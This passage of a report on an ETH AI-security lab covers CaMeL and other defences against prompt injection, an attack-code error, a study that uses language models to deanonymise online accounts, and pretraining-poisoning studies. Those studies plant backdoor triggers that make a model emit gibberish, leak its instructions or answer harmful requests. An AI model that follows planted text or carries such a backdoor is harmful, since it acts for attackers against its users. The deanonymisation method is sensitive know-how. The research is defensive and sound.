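CaMeL splits the agent's work between two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program of the steps to take. The second reads emails, files and web pages and extracts the values the program needs, but it can't call any tools. Ordinary software runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may see it. Anything computed from a value inherits its label. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against a security policy.

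In one AgentDojo example, a bill contains planted text. CaMeL's program reads the bill, extracts the account number and amount, and makes one payment. The planted text can't add a second payment, because the model that wrote the program was never given that text. It might still cause the model that reads the bill to return the attacker's account number. But the number is labelled as coming from a file that outsiders can write to, so the policy can block the payment or require the user to confirm it. Choosing the tools in advance, the simpler defence tested with AgentDojo, can't stop this attack.

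On AgentDojo, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. In the median case, it used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. The seven-point drop in tasks solved is modest, but nearly tripling the running cost could matter a great deal to a company with millions of users.

"Provable" means that an agent can't break the policy, so the guarantee protects users only as well as the policy does. Someone has to write rules for every tool and keep them up to date. If the rules ask for confirmation too often, users may start to approve everything without reading it. CaMeL also can't stop planted text from corrupting an answer that triggers no tool call, such as a summary of an email. Some information can leak indirectly, for instance through how many times a program repeats a step. The approach works poorly for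 open-ended requests like "do whatever this email asks", because no one can write the plan before reading the email.

In June 2025, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues published a broader guide, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six design patterns that prevent this and apply them to ten examples, including a customer service bot and a coding assistant. In the strictest pattern, the model only picks an action from a fixed list and never sees the result. In another, a separate model reads each document in isolation and may return only something harmless, such as yes or no. All six make the agent less flexible. The authors came from ETH, Invariant Labs, IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, though this doesn't show that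 the companies use the patterns. They are listed alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who led the work.

There is better evidence of influence on Google's Chrome browser. Google's *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (December 2025) describes a second model that vets each action the browser's agent proposes. This model receives a description of the action but not the web page, so planted text can't reach it directly. Google, which had employed most of the people who developed CaMeL, names it as a partial inspiration, alongside an older proposal to separate a trusted model from one that reads untrusted data. This documents CaMeL's influence on a shipped product, but not adoption of CaMeL itself. Chrome's checker is a language model making a judgment, and it lacks CaMeL's guarantee.

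In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper by Tramèr and researchers from several organisations, reported that published defences often fail against attackers who adapt to them. This strengthened the case for building security into an agent's design.

### A coding error in an attack

In November 2024, Jie Zhang of the lab, with Kristina Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr, published an attack on a defence for image classifiers by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan. The defence combines predictions from different layers of a network, which receives noisy versions of the image at several resolutions. The attack paper reported that the defence's accuracy fell to nearly zero under attack.

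In such tests, the attacker may change each colour value of a pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255, so that a person would hardly notice. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the attack's code broke this rule. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the 8-step limit from the previous round's image instead of the original. The changes added up to about 16 steps after two rounds and 24 after three, and could reach 160, enough noise to obscure the picture.

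Zhang agreed with Fort's diagnosis by email on December 10. Two days later, Tramèr publicly called the problem "an unfortunate mistake" but maintained that the paper's conclusions didn't change drastically (floriantramer.bsky.social, 2024). His reasons were that accuracy under attack on CIFAR pictures was still at most about 15%, and that there was clear evidence of gradient masking, in which a defence hides the information attackers use to find harmful changes without making the model much harder to fool.

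The corrected version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) acknowledges the bug and thanks Fort. With the limit properly enforced, the attack cut accuracy from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, and from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10. The defence is therefore much weaker than its inventors' tests had suggested, but the first version was wrong to imply that it was worthless.

Fort reports a preliminary figure of more than 20% on CIFAR-100, using a stronger version of the defence than the public demonstration that the lab had attacked. The two results are compatible because they concern different models. Fort's figure is an upper bound, since a better attack could lower it. He adds that some successful attacks also fooled people. When he showed two altered images to a lecture audience, most people gave the same answer as the model. If this is common, the usual test underrates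 some defences, but the evidence is weak because he showed only two images and the audience chose from a short list of answers.

No company changed a product over this dispute, but it matters to the lab's standing, which depends on other people trusting its attacks, and the lab led this paper itself. Fort examined the code while it was in a private repository and found the error less than three weeks after the paper appeared. The main conclusion survived, but the near-zero figure was the result of a bug.

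## Teaching at ETH, members' careers and ties to industry

Tramèr teaches AI security to many students outside the lab. His CV lists four courses at ETH. He has co-taught Information Security Lab since 2022, Large Language Models since 2023 and Applied Cryptography since 2024. He also began teaching Privacy Enhancing Technologies in 2024.

### Courses and mentoring

The course Large Language Models is a general introduction that starts from probability theory, so students need no interest in security to take it. In the schedule for ETH Zürich's *Large Language Models, Spring 2023* (2023), Tramèr has six hours of lectures, about a seventh of the total, on security and misuse, harms, memorised training data, and where the data comes from. In ETH Zürich's *Large Language Models, Spring 2024* (2023), he has 13 hours, or about a third. The new topics include safety evaluation, failure modes and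 differential privacy, and there is a tutorial on jailbreaking. The final exam counts for half the mark and covers all the lectures, including his. *Teaching assistant for Large Language Models* (2025) mentions prompt injection among the topics of the 2025 course.

Less is public about master's students. The advising section of Tramèr's CV lists only the current group, so it is hard to tell which of the lab's many co-authors were writing a master's thesis. Rando earned a master's degree at ETH before starting his doctorate there.

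Tramèr also mentors for MATS, a program that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with established researchers (MATS profile, *Florian Tramèr*). A MATS fellow and lab members have written at least one paper together. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can identify who is behind an anonymous account. Simon Lermen, the fellow, shares first authorship with Paleka, and Aerni and Tramèr are co-authors.

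They took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to identify the person from what was left, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave up on almost all the others.

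In a second experiment, the researchers had a model extract clues from posts, search a fixed set of profiles for similar people, and reason about the best candidates. They tuned the system so that 99% of its guesses were right. It then matched 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the correct LinkedIn profile, compared with 4.4% for search without the reasoning step and 0.1% for an adaptation of an older method.

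Lermen and colleagues warn that success rates may be lower for other users, who probably take more care to stay anonymous than people who link their real names. The low cost is still worrying, because a skilled investigator could follow the same clues but would rarely find it worth spending hours on one person.

### Where members have gone

Rando is the only member of the lab documented as having moved to an AI company's safety team. He writes that he is a safety researcher at Anthropic and is finishing his doctorate. His current interests include data poisoning and the security of agents. He previously interned on a safety team at Meta in the summer of 2024.

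Debenedetti, the first author of the AgentDojo and CaMeL papers, has become a research scientist at the AI Sequrity Company while finishing the doctorate. The company is a start-up in the security industry and doesn't develop frontier models.

No move is documented for the others. Tramèr's CV of January 2026 still lists Paleka, Aerni, Zhang, Nikolić, Lukas Fluri, Pura Peetathawatchai and the postdoc Avital Shafran in the group. Paleka and Aerni also gave ETH as their affiliation on the deanonymisation paper in February. The CV does not list another student, Xin Chen, but PRALab, which hosted a talk by Chen in October 2025, names Tramèr and Andreas Krause as Chen's joint supervisors.

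The lab is only four years old and most of its doctoral students have yet to graduate, so it is too early to tell from one move whether the lab regularly sends people to company safety teams.

The number would be larger if it included frequent co-authors. Carlini left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Milad Nasr, first author of the work on extracting ChatGPT's training data, went from Google DeepMind to OpenAI, where MATS's profile *Milad Nasr* still listed him in December 2025. By June 2026, the conference program from Stanford (2026) listed both at Anthropic. Neither trained at the lab, so their careers don't show what it does for its students, but at least three of Tramèr's regular collaborators now work at Anthropic.

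### Data poisoning, from a $60 attack to a study at Anthropic

When researchers join a company, their subject can move with them, as happened with data poisoning. In hundreds of papers, researchers had assumed that an attacker could change some of a model's training data, and studied how much damage this would do. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked the practical question of whether an attacker could get poisoned data into a training set at all.

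Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because storing and sharing the pictures would be expensive and raise copyright problems. Anyone who trains on such a dataset has to download the pictures themselves, sometimes years later. In the meantime, some of the domain names expire, and whoever buys one controls what people then download from it.

For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images. Earlier research had found this share sufficient for some attacks, but in that research the attacker could also write the captions, which buying a domain doesn't allow. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of the ten datasets the researchers examined.

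A second attack targets Wikipedia. Developers often train on periodic copies of the whole encyclopedia, and articles are copied in a predictable order. An attacker can therefore edit an article just before it is copied. The false version stays in the copy even though volunteers usually undo vandalism on the live site within minutes.

The researchers told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the first attack. Six adopted the recommended defence of publishing a digital fingerprint of every picture, so that the downloader can reject any that have changed. This check also rejects pictures that a website has only resized. The researchers supplied code for these checks to the most popular download tool. This is direct evidence of practical influence on dataset maintainers, though not on AI companies. The lab can claim only part of the credit, since five of the nine authors were at Google and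 only Paleka and Tramèr were at ETH.

Developers first pretrain a chatbot's model on text from the web, then train it further on selected conversations to make it helpful and safe, so poisoned text in the pretraining data may not affect the finished chatbot. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) studied whether the effects of such poisoning survive the second stage. The joint first authors are Yiming Zhang of Carnegie Mellon University (not the lab's Jie Zhang) and Rando, who describes the paper as work done at Meta. Tramèr was one of three senior authors.

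They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiments, 0.1% of this text was poisoned. They tried four attacks:

- making the model produce gibberish when it sees a secret trigger phrase
- making it repeat its confidential instructions when it sees the trigger
- making it answer harmful requests when it sees the trigger
- making it prefer one product to another, or believe a false fact, with no trigger at all

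All but the third attack survived the chat training. Some poisoned models always responded to the trigger with gibberish but behaved normally without it, so ordinary testing would probably miss the problem. The gibberish attack survived even when only 0.001% of the text was poisoned. The third attack's failure is reassuring because that attack would most directly help someone misuse a model.

For a model trained on a trillion tokens, poisoning 0.1% of the data means poisoning a billion tokens, so the attack seemed to become harder as models grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The 13 authors came mainly from the UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Rando was one of four core contributors and the only author to list ETH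 as an affiliation; he also listed Anthropic. Carlini, by then also at Anthropic, was a senior adviser. Tramèr was not an author.

They reused the gibberish attack from the 2024 study. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers put 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training data of models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each model size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They ran each of the eight combinations of model and dataset size three times with each number of poisoned documents, for a total of 72 models.

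To measure success, the researchers used perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. For a text of *n* tokens, to which a model assigns probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln pᵢ).

If every token has a probability of 1%, the perplexity is 100. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, perplexity had risen by more than 200 for every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack didn't work.

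The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data, but only 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest. If success depended on the poisoned share of the training data, an attack that needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest. It didn't, possibly because larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the greater amount of clean text.

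This makes poisoning look much easier, since almost anyone could put 250 pages online. But an attacker would still have to get them past any filters the developer uses, and the largest model tested was far smaller than today's leading ones. Gibberish is also more of a nuisance than a danger. Souly and colleagues also planted a more harmful backdoor, which made a model answer dangerous requests, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. However, they planted it during fine-tuning, the later stage of training, where developers usually have tighter control over the data. In another experiment, a trigger that made a model switch from English to German gradually became less effective as training continued on clean text.

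The lab contributed indirectly to this last study. Anthropic's research on its own risks drew on an attack that two lab members had helped to develop, and one of them took part in the research. The lab thus influenced what Anthropic studies. A change in how Anthropic selects its training data would be stronger evidence of influence, but there is no public sign of one. Other researchers are continuing the work. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) cites all three studies and examines whether poisoned web pages could make an agent take a harmful action, not just write harmful text.

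### Invariant Labs, grants and independence

The same connections raise the question of how independent the lab is from the industry it tests. Tramèr's ties to Google began with an internship in 2018. Andreas Terzis hosted him during his subsequent year at Google Brain and later co-authored the papers on the $60 attack and CaMeL. In 2024, Tramèr received research awards from Google and Amazon.

His CV also lists 2024 grants from the AI Safety Fund, Schmidt Sciences, FAR AI, Lightspeed and the Foresight Institute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up the AI Safety Fund with philanthropic donors. Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic organisation founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, made him a gift in 2018, and the Swiss National Science Foundation, which distributes public money, funded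 a project in 2023. The CV doesn't give amounts, so it doesn't show how much the lab depends on any of these funders.

The most direct financial tie is Invariant Labs, which Tramèr co-founded and has advised since 2024. The company spun off from ETH that year and built tools for securing AI agents. The security company Snyk bought it in June 2025 for an undisclosed price, according to SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025).

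The lab has good reasons to work this closely with companies. Few university groups could pretrain 72 language models, and the 2024 poisoning study also relied on work at Meta. When researchers recovered the hidden sizes of OpenAI's models, only OpenAI could confirm the results. Close contact probably also helps warnings reach someone who can fix the problem.

But access can come with conditions. The researchers withheld two of those sizes at OpenAI's request. Financial interests are a more serious concern. Invariant Labs, which sells protection for agents, helped build AgentDojo, and it benefits when a test shows that agents are unsafe. The grant described in Schmidt Sciences' profile *Florian Tramèr* pays for research on guardrails against prompt injection, which is close to the company's business. The profile mentions Tramèr's role at Invariant Labs, so the overlap is at least public.

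This concern is weaker for AgentDojo because anyone can run the test. The US and British exercise also showed that its original attacks had, if anything, made a model look safer than it was.

It is harder to check whether these ties affect which questions the lab studies. A student who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason not to embarrass it, and so does a professor whose collaborators work there. The deanonymisation paper is some evidence against such an effect. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. Lermen and colleagues, including Carlini of Anthropic, gave their agent 33 of the interviews. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct, though they couldn't fully verify this. They published the result even though it showed that Anthropic's redactions had failed to protect some participants. But another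 researcher had already identified six scientists from the same interviews, so withholding the result would have done little to protect the company.
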